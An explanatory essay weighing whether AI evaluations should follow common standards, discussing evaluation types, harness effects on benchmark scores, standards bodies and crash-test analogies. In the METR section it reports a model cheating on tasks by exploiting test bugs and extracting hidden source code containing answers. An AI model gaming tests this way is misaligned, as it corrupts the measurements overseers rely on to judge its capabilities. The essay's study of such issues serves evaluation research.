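# Whether standardised AI evaluations would help or harm

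## What an AI evaluation is, and what can be standardised in one

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as arithmetic or translation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Governments, AI companies and third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) run such tests, mostly using their own methods.

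Some people want common technical standards for AI evaluations. A technical standard is an agreed, written specification of how to do, describe or measure something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Opponents argue that AI changes too fast for anyone to fix a good test in writing. They also fear formulaic testing, in which evaluators run a procedure because it is required and stop asking whether it still measures the risk. One narrower proposal is a list of redline capabilities that every evaluator would have to test for, using any method. Another is a set of required contents for evaluation reports.

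The dispute matters because people act on evaluation results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, described evaluations as a key tool for deciding whether a system has sufficient safeguards for its deployment. Several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act also incorporate benchmarks, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. But UK AISI considered the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), evaluations are hard to use for companies, regulators and international exchange at once while nobody can compare test conditions and results.

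### Four kinds of evaluation

An automated benchmark is a set of questions or short tasks that software gives the model. Often a second language model grades the answers, using a rubric that domain experts wrote; UK AISI calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts. Benchmarks are cheap to run and cover a wide range of topics, but they look nothing like the way people use a model, and UK AISI advises against making strong claims based on them alone.

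In an agent evaluation, the model works through a task of many steps inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a computer system. These challenges are easy to grade because the model either finds the flag or does not.

In expert red teaming, a specialist tests the model over an extended session. The specialist may work through the steps of a particular crime to see how much the model helps, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This gives a more detailed picture than a benchmark, but it takes expert time, and evaluators usually test each scenario only once.

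A human uplift study compares how well people do with the model and with only existing tools, such as internet search, using a separate group for each. The difference is the uplift. This comes closest to measuring what policymakers want to know, which is how much a would-be attacker gains. These studies are slow, and researchers have to choose harmless tasks that are still informative about harm.

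UK AISI has piloted a sequence that combines these methods. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they find something worrying, the team spends a week or two on manual work to draw out the model's best performance, along with some red teaming. Large jumps in capability lead to full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks. The institute does not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones. If a benchmark misses a capability, the later stages may never happen, so whoever sets the benchmark also partly decides which models are tested further.

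### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluation below is invented, but its steps follow the order that Apollo Research, an evaluations company, described in a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in early 2024.

An institute worries that a criminal with little training could use a model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. The institute's team writes a threat model, which describes who could do what harm and by what steps. The four steps here are getting into the network, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines and encrypting the records. Security specialists check that real attacks follow these steps.

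The team then builds forty capture-the-flag tasks, ten for each step. It gives the model a command line, ten attempts at each task and a fixed computing budget per attempt. Before the real run, it tries different prompts on separate practice tasks to get the best performance from the model, which evaluators call elicitation. Tuning prompts on the test tasks would inflate the score. The team also repeats some tasks with reworded prompts because, as Apollo Research warned, exact wording can have a surprisingly large effect.

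The model captures the flag at least once in ten attempts on 24 of the 40 tasks, or 60%, but on its first attempt it solves only 14, or 35%. The institute had decided in advance that a model which solves half the tasks needs stronger safeguards before release, so this model meets the threshold only if later attempts count. The team counts the best of ten because a criminal can try as often as he likes, and it recommends the safeguards. It adds in its report that 19 of the 24 solved tasks belong to the first two steps, so the evidence that the model could carry a beginner through the whole attack is much weaker.

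### Six things a standard could fix

"Standardise evaluations" could mean fixing any of six parts of this exercise, and the consequences are quite different.

| Part | What a standard would fix in the hospital example | What the evaluator would still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | The meaning of "attempt", "solved" and "red teaming" | The whole test |
| Capabilities covered | Every evaluator tests for help with network intrusion | How to test for it |
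| Protocol | The forty tasks, the harness, the prompts, ten attempts, the budget | What the score implies |
| Grading | A task counts as solved after one success in ten attempts | Tasks, prompts and tools |
| Threshold | Half the tasks solved means stronger safeguards | How to elicit the model's best performance |
| Report | The evaluator discloses the tasks, the methods, both scores and the reasoning | The whole test |

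Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation more finely, into target, task, evaluated system, inputs, grading, measurement and analysis. Most of these elements fall within the protocol and the grading. None is reserved for the threshold, which is used to turn a measurement into a decision.

Vocabulary matters because a regulator that required "red teaming" without defining it could receive any of three kinds of testing. Apollo Research uses the term for an active search for a specific capability, which can show that the capability exists but not how often it would appear in normal use. UK AISI uses it for probing by domain experts of both capabilities and safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes, uses it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for adversarial probing that looks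 for vulnerabilities.

Even if evaluators agreed on terms, they could still test for different dangers. UK AISI chose its areas by asking where the potential harm was greatest, where government expertise added something, and what others were not already doing. Another institute could apply the same criteria and choose different areas. UK AISI also found that performance varies greatly between cyber domains, so two evaluators who agreed only to test "cyber" could get very different results. In the hospital example, an evaluator who tested only the last two steps would have seen 5 successes in 20 tasks and might have been reassured.

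Most people who object to standardisation have the protocol in mind. NAAIMES defines it as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, from the choice of items and the format of the prompts to the scoring. Differences in these details can change a model's score considerably. In late 2024, three NAAIMES members, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which they published as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores on grade-school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers in different ways. After debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the British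 and 96.4% for the Americans.

On a reading-comprehension test, the gap had a different cause. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time on detailed instructions, and got a score of 82.7. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3, while Singapore got 77.5. A common protocol could have prevented the mathematics discrepancy with almost no drawback. For reading comprehension, requiring everyone to use the British prompt would probably have made the three scores closer, but it would have hidden the better performance the model showed with the American prompt.

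Grading is part of the protocol, but NAAIMES gives different advice about it than about the rest. It recommends that evaluators always keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders comparable, but says that how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Identical prompts suit a study of how a given prompt works, while an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may need a different prompt for each model. So NAAIMES does not recommend fixing the whole protocol every time, even though its purpose is shared methods.

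UK AISI has called for a shared standard on risk and capability thresholds and on the safeguards that should follow when a model crosses one. It hopes eventually to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and to state in advance which results count as above it. But an institute that uses different tasks can't apply a numerical threshold such as "half the tasks". A threshold in words, such as "can guide a beginner through a network intrusion", still applies when the test changes, but each evaluator has to judge whether the evidence meets it.

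A reporting standard does not change how the testing is done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the reports that developers publish about their models, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. In the hospital example, a full report would contain both the 60% and the 35%, and a reader who found the best-of-ten rule too generous could make their own judgement. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agreed that evaluators should communicate their methods, choices and justifications and that report templates help, but participants in its discussions reached no consensus on how flexible the templates should be.

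A standard can also set how evaluators design a test without fixing the test itself. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) announces a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments suited to their own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests".

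### Who writes the standards

Formal standards usually come from dedicated organisations. The main international ones for AI include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In Europe, a joint committee of the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC has the task of writing standards to support the AI Act. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) distinguished developing standards from setting them, two stages that are often conflated. Development means identifying good practice and writing it up as guidelines, which an organisation then turns into actionable and often enforceable rules at the setting stage. Most existing work on standards for dangerous-capability evaluations is development.

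NIST, the American national body, works mainly through voluntary guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation opened a draft on automated benchmarks for comment in January 2026, with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. But NIST does not always favour flexibility. In August 2026, the month it presented its customisable framework, it also launched a common testbed where developers run models on unseen data, as Bordoloi (2026) reported in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The testbed focuses initially on image analysis.

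NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted that it does not set standards, but thought it could build consensus that would later inform formal standards. Its first guide, from July 2026, covers automated evaluations but not agent evaluations, red teaming or uplift studies. The invented hospital evaluation would therefore fall outside the guide, although NAAIMES considers many of the same practices applicable to agents. The members intend to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

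Companies and researchers write specifications too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, publishes guidance on testing. People at research organisations and a university wrote the STREAM reporting standard. Neither has legal force of its own, but a regulator or formal standards body can adopt such work later.

### Where the dispute came from

The current argument took shape in 2024, after NIST asked the public for advice on AI guidelines and standards in December 2023. Apollo Research's reply contains much of both sides. The company called the field nascent and urged investment in a "Science of Evaluations" that would make methods robust, reliable and reproducible, with NIST codifying them as the field matured. But it also warned that without independent guidance soon, the bar for evaluations could end up too low, and it recommended voluntary international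 standards, reviewed regularly, perhaps once a year. It wanted minimum requirements for reports, modelled on the guidelines medical researchers use. In its reply to the same request, the think tank IAPS (2024) emphasised that guidelines should describe the outcomes an evaluation ought to achieve and leave the technical methods open.

By July 2024 the debate included the role of government AI institutes. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) summarised an expert workshop convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Participants suggested that the institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties, and the memo covers the questions and tradeoffs these functions raised. Later that year, Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) set out three ways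 for the institutes to work with established standards organisations.

In July 2024, NIST published a plan for AI standards that listed measurement methods among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. But, as Araujo and colleagues pointed out, NIST added that some protocols, including red teaming, might need further work first. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, still found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise in advanced AI, when to do it, and who should.

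## The case for testing every model the same way

Some supporters of standards want every evaluator to test every model under one common protocol. They argue that people who act on evaluation results need to compare them, that developers who choose their own tests can choose flattering ones, that shared tests cost less and outsiders can repeat them, and that companies need to know in advance what will satisfy a regulator. All four claims are largely true, but some of these benefits don't require a common protocol.

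### How far a score depends on convention

On newer tests, the choice of harness or grading rule can change a score by much more than the nine points that separated the American and British institutes' results on reading comprehension.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and finish each level. Humans can solve all the games. A model's score depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with the median for people who finished the level.

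In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

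The different reasoning effort settings behind the two headline scores explain very little of the gap between them. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from two months earlier, explains why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again on each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize's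 own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

Grading conventions can matter just as much. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, measures models by their "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays experts to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the experts' time. The 50% time horizon is the expert time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model has about an even chance on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

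When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. By cheating, METR means that the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of a task instead of solving it. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
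| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated; far outside the range METR trusts |

The estimates are unstable partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, as the news site The Decoder pointed out. An earlier model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's estimate would be lower than that under METR's usual rule, although the interval is too wide to be sure. If successful cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead. A government that wanted to scrutinise the more capable model more closely could pick either one, depending on how cheating is scored.

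So the first premise is right that results from different protocols can be close to useless for comparison. A common protocol would also make comparisons more precise. In January, METR (2026) put the error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, but noted that the error is somewhat smaller when comparing models with each other, because their performance is correlated. A task that is unusually easy for its length tends to raise every model's score, so some of this error cancels, but only if the models are tested on the same tasks.

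But agreeing on a convention doesn't make the number correct. METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This also supports common methods, since METR's trend line exists only because it has put models released since 2019 through comparable tests.

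### Four aims for an evaluation

Comparability is only one desirable quality in an evaluation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisations RAND and Interface, proposes four aims that standards should serve and suggests practices for each. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the term used in the EU's AI Act.

A result is internally valid if it is true within the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. The paper cites an experiment in which a model's results on one set of questions varied noticeably across ten runs with the same wording. An evaluator can guard against this by setting the sample size and statistical tests in advance. In the invented hospital evaluation, the institute would work out how many tasks and attempts it needs to tell a score of 35% from one of 50%.

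External validity is how well a test result predicts what the model would do outside the test. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta's safety testing of Llama 3 on this ground. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone had removed its safeguards, which can be done cheaply with some further training. Strong elicitation, including this kind of training, would improve external validity.

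An evaluation is reproducible if the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results. This requires evaluators to document the test environment and release their code and data securely. An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own systems without rebuilding it, for example because it uses software that works with any model.

None of these aims strictly requires everyone to run the same test. For the hospital evaluation to be reproducible, a second team must be able to repeat it, but other institutes can still use different evaluations. Using the same harness for every model can even reduce external validity, because the harness that works best for one model may handicap another. METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on practice tasks, then runs its standard tasks with the same scoring rules. Its results are comparable in that every model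 gets the same tasks and a reasonable attempt at good conditions. ARC Prize's Standard harness makes results comparable in a stricter sense, because the conditions are identical.

Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes this quickly, and proposed a European taskforce to keep the standards up to date.

### Who chooses the test

A developer that chooses its own test conditions can report scores from the ones that suit it. OpenAI gave a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement for Astra. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread in the press was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. TNW had published this comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%. Astra was still much better than Sol, but the comparison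 exaggerated the gap.

OpenAI was advertising a capable model, so a high score helped it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score can suit the developer better, because a high one may lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and a score of 80% required stronger safeguards, a developer could keep Astra under the threshold by choosing the Standard harness, without falsifying anything.

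A common protocol would take this choice away from the developer. But someone has to write the protocol, and identical conditions can favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes the reasoning particularly disadvantages them. Models that write better notes would do better under the same rules.

Another way to take the choice away is to have an independent organisation design and run the test, but the company may still control what the public learns about the results. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.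 A common protocol would have the same weakness unless its rules also covered publication.

### Sharing the cost

Building an evaluation is expensive, and much of the work is unrelated to the danger being tested. Someone has to connect the model to its tools, isolate the computer it works on, run hundreds of attempts and record what happened. If every organisation writes its own software for this, they all have to solve the same problems, and they can't easily run each other's tests.

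UK AISI developed Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the company replaced its own framework because it wanted to stop duplicating work and had found it painful to convert its evaluations for partners who used different software. METR had developed its own Task Standard, a common format for tasks, and Vivaria, a platform that could run them, but it now recommends Inspect for new projects and is winding down the development of new features for Vivaria. By September 2025, a public collection called Inspect Evals held more than 90 evaluations. Its maintainers listed UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among its users in a description on the funding platform Manifund.

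The organisations have therefore partly converged without any legal requirement, mainly by sharing software. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what UK AISI requires from people who submit tests for its collection on autonomous systems. Contributors must use Inspect, follow a template for the code, describe the test in a standard form and make the scoring fully automatic. They must also show that a person or an advanced model can complete at least one example, and check the records of a trial run for technical failures that might lower the score. Every submission includes a unique string of characters so that evaluators can later check whether the test has leaked into a model's training data.

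These rules leave the tasks to the contributor, though UK AISI fixes the packaging and some quality checks. The default harness is Inspect's basic agent, but UK AISI asks contributors to build a custom agent if it would materially improve performance. The harness therefore varies by design, which is close to the opposite of a single shared protocol.

The savings are largest for tests that are already cheap, because fully automatic scoring rules out expert red teaming and human uplift studies, which take the most time and money. Outsiders can also repeat a test only if they have both the tasks and access to the model. METR and other evaluators keep many of their tasks private because the tests would lose their value if models saw the answers in training. In practice, only a small number of institutes that trust each other with the material could repeat a dangerous-capability evaluation.

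### Knowing what will satisfy a regulator

The EU's AI Act shows why companies want predictable tests. It requires developers to evaluate any of their general-purpose models that present systemic risk. Paskov and colleagues pointed out in November 2024 that poor results could lead the AI Office to request safety measures, take a model off the market or, in extreme cases, impose fines. At the time, the office had not yet settled how these evaluations should work. A company that doesn't know how its model will be evaluated has to guess which tests to pay for, and it may learn only after training the model that it guessed wrong.

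Having several regulators makes the problem worse. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow, warned that companies could face overlapping and confusing regimes if every government develops its own standards. She noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body.

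This premise supports a fixed protocol more directly than the others do. If the regulator publishes the forty tasks and the pass mark, the company knows what its model must do to pass and can test it during development. The company can also train the model for the test, which is a serious objection. Published criteria for an acceptable evaluation would give less certainty, because a regulator could still reject a company's method, but several governments could agree on them more easily. If each government fixed its own protocol, a company would have certainty within each country but face incompatible tests across them. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, doubts that any single third-party evaluator could set global standards.

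### What crash tests achieved

Supporters of common tests sometimes cite the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which crashes new cars under published procedures and rates them with up to five stars. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, two of whom worked for the programme, told its history in *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (2016). When it began in 1997, European law required only one full-scale crash test, which limited how far the steering column could intrude into the car. Euro NCAP tested frontal and side impacts and the protection of pedestrians. Some critics claimed that the criteria were so severe that no car could ever get four stars, then the maximum, but the Volvo S40 got four stars five months after the first results. Manufacturers eventually began paying for tests of their own cars.

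The ratings also predict injury risk in real crashes. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (2019), Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden and nearly 58,000 occupant injuries. Occupants of five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than occupants of two-star cars, and a 40% lower risk of fatal injury.

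It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the ratings. In October 1998, the EU began requiring front and side impact tests based on the same research. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward credited the legal standards with halving deaths among vehicle occupants. The law and the ratings probably reinforced each other. A car that only meets the legal requirements gets no stars, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, so manufacturers had a reason to exceed them.

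Euro NCAP tests all cars under the same protocols, but it revises those protocols often. By 2007, so many cars had five stars for adult protection that the rating hardly distinguished between them, and it could not account for new crash-prevention technology. Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with a single overall rating in 2009 and has kept changing the tests since. Euro NCAP (2025) announced the largest revision since 2009 for 2026, and it now updates the protocols every three years.

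Euro NCAP also learned not to rely on the crash test alone. Because dummies were always seated the same way, their knees hit the same small areas of the dashboard, and manufacturers made sure those areas were relatively free of hazards. In real crashes, people's knees can hit almost any part they can reach, so Euro NCAP's inspectors examine the whole area and deduct points for hazards that the dummy's knees didn't hit. Car safety testing has much more settled methods than AI evaluation, and its standard test still needed an open-ended inspection alongside it.

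The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Euro NCAP can compare its ratings with the injuries in hundreds of thousands of crashes. Nobody has a similar record of biological attacks with and without help from AI, and compiling one would mean waiting for attacks to happen. If a common AI test measured the wrong thing, every institute might make the same mistake for years without finding out.

A crash test also specifies the crash, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find the most an unknown attacker could do with a model. The attacker chooses the harness, and Astra's scores show how much difference a harness can make. Unlike cars, models can also cheat, as Sol did.

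Finally, a car manufacturer that wants five stars from Euro NCAP has to build a car that protects its occupants better in the test, whereas a developer that wants a low score for a dangerous capability can either make the model less dangerous or test it badly. Euro NCAP's success is therefore good evidence that published common tests can push companies to improve, but weaker evidence that they would uncover capabilities a company would rather not find.

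### Would disclosure be enough?

If evaluators disclosed exactly what they did, perhaps they could keep their own protocols and let readers compare the results. How well this would work depends on which parts of the protocols differ.

Disclosure can be nearly enough for grading. METR had a record of every run, so it could score Sol's cheating in three ways and publish all the results. Anyone who disagrees with METR's usual rule can use another row of the table. If METR had followed a common standard that required only the first figure, readers would have learned less.

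Disclosing the harness doesn't make scores comparable, because nobody can work out from the records of a run with one harness what the model would have done with another. A careful reader can learn from the disclosure that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different tests, but not what Sol would have scored under Astra's conditions. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol doesn't answer that either, since it comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% comes from a semi-private set. To compare the models fairly, someone has to run both under the same conditions. Less careful readers may miss the disclosure altogether. ARC Prize labels its two harnesses, but the misleading comparison spread anyway.

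ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could similarly run each model once under a common protocol, then do whatever further elicitation they think it needs. They would use the first result to compare models and base any decision about safeguards on the higher of the two. This would cost more than a single test, and it would work best for automated evaluations, since no two sessions with a human expert are the same. Busy readers might also look only at the common score, which could be the lower one.

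The common run is more useful for some decisions than for others. A regulator that wants to treat companies equally or follow progress over time needs results from the same conditions. The institute in the hospital example has to decide whether one particular model needs stronger safeguards, so it needs to know how much that model could help a criminal. It would learn very little from a rival model's score under identical prompts.

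## Whether standards can keep up with the models

Even people who would like a common test may doubt that anyone can write one in time. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful tests of AI models expire quickly.
2. Standards take a long time to write and revise.
3. So a standard test will often be obsolete by the time anyone has to use it.

Both premises are largely true. The conclusion follows for a standard that names particular tasks, such as the forty in the hospital example, but is much weaker for one that sets rules for building, grading or replacing tasks.

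### How long a test lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. A saturated test can no longer distinguish the best models, because they all score close to the maximum.

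The corrected set came out in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The corrections may explain some of the rise in scores, but they can hardly explain all of it, since scores rose by more than ninety points.

Errors can also make a test unusable before models reach the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic checks decide whether each fix works. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 82 of the full set of 500, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a score and leaked problems raise it, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether it was too low or too high. In July 2026,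 OpenAI also abandoned the successor, SWE-bench Pro, after finding faulty tasks in it.

Even a sound test can be too limited to measure the strongest models precisely. METR's test, for example, has too few long tasks.

These tests measure mathematics and programming, but saturation has different consequences in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose every new model solves all forty hospital tasks. The institute can no longer use the tasks to rank the models, but it can still conclude that each one needs the safeguards it requires for models that solve half. It would need harder tasks to find out whether the newest model could also break into a much better defended network, which might call for stricter safeguards.

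Faulty tasks are more dangerous than saturated ones in this setting. If a model solves 22 of the 40 tasks but faulty checks reject four of its solutions, its score falls from 55% to 45%. That puts the model below the threshold, so the institute doesn't recommend the safeguards. Such mistakes are a reason to allow quick corrections to a standard test, even if models are improving slowly.

### How long a standard takes

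An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards whose positions differed as much as possible, including people who write standards at formal bodies, people at competing organisations such as business consortia, and officials and companies that use standards. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this variety because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation writing them. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

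Formal bodies are slow mainly because they work by consensus. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observing countries. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is as long as the shortest schedule for writing a standard. Some interviewees also said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further. Many people couldn't take part consistently, so new members kept joining and reopened questions that the group had almost settled.

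There are faster routes, such as having an outside organisation write a specification and submit it to ISO for approval. But Roberts and Ziosi considered these routes still slow compared with AI development, and warned that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the rules they want. Formal committees also lack some of the people who know the newest models best. Interviewees described several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, as largely absent.

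The committee's work on bias shows how a standard can fall behind the technology. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in AI systems. It does not focus on large language models, although ChatGPT had made them famous in late 2022. Many existing standards assume a system that sorts things into categories, such as job applicants to accept or reject. An evaluator can test such a system by comparing the acceptance rates of different groups. A language model writes text on any subject, and people agree much less about what a fair result would be.

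Standards are still quicker to change than laws. In an Effective Altruism Forum post written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung attributed this to lower bureaucratic and legal overhead. But the advantage can disappear when a law cites a particular edition of a standard, because a new edition changes nobody's legal duties until the government adopts it. CEN and CENELEC have also fallen behind schedule with their standards for the AI Act. Companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the delay leaves them uncertain about what will count as compliance.

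### A timeline for one test

The table shows when FrontierMath Tier 4 would have become a published international standard under each of the three ISO schedules if a committee had decided to standardise it on the day it appeared, in July 2025.

| Development time | Publication | Time since models saturated the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | January 2027 | 4 months |
| 24 months | July 2027 | 10 months |
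| 36 months | July 2028 | 22 months |

The test would have expired before publication under every schedule. The assumptions are also optimistic, because a sensible committee would want some experience with a test before standardising it. A regulator would then need more time to make the standard binding, and companies would need notice.

But FrontierMath is a convenient example for the sceptics, because models' scores on it rose so quickly. A human uplift study would go out of date more slowly, because comparing people with and without the model makes sense however good the model gets. Researchers may have to choose harder tasks, but they can keep the same rules for assigning participants to groups and calculating the difference. A standard for those rules could still be usable after three years.

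The same applies to parts of an automated test. The forty hospital tasks might last a year, but a requirement to set the number of attempts in advance, or to have a second person check a sample of the automatic grades, could last much longer.

### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi recommended that formal standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which practice is well established, and that newer organisations handle "leading-edge" technical ones. A formal standard would set out general rules and processes, and a separate technical specification would contain the detailed requirements. A standard that gives a shipping container's dimensions and required performance is enough to build and test one, but Roberts and Ziosi thought that AI needs a further layer below the standard because formal bodies can't produce sufficiently detailed guidance on the latest testing methods in time.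 For example, they suggested that an evaluator could follow a process set out in a standard and use benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as part of it.

In the hospital example, the formal standard could require a threat model, tasks that experts have checked against it, and a rule for replacing tasks that have become too easy. A government institute would maintain the forty tasks and could change them without revising the standard.

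Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was to let newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet. ISO competed with the Internet Engineering Task Force to develop internet standards and had little success. But internet companies had a strong reason to agree on something, because computers that follow different rules can't communicate. An AI model works just as well for its users if nobody has tested it in the standard way. Companies therefore need outside pressure to adopt safety standards, and formal bodies can help supply it through certification and their links with governments. The other alternative was for the formal bodies to speed up, but Roberts and Ziosi feared that this would weaken the careful consensus that makes formal standards credible and still leave the bodies slower than the newer organisations.

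Government AI institutes are obvious partners for the formal standards bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the institutes as well placed because they have technical expertise, international contacts and a government institution's ability to bring people together. In 2025, however, Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' relationships with the formal bodies appeared weak. The institutes can also be slow. NAAIMES published its first guide 20 months after its launch, although it presumably spent only part of that time on the guide.

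The evidence for this advice has limits. Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for bias in language models, a case they did not intend to represent every area of AI. Bias is unusually hard to standardise across borders. One participant noted that a system built to follow an American rule of thumb for fair selection rates would be illegal in the UK. Countries probably disagree less about whether a model has broken into a test network, so a committee might reach consensus on cyber evaluations sooner. But a committee open to dozens of countries is a poor place to discuss the details of a biological weapons test, which strengthens the case for leaving the tasks to a smaller group.

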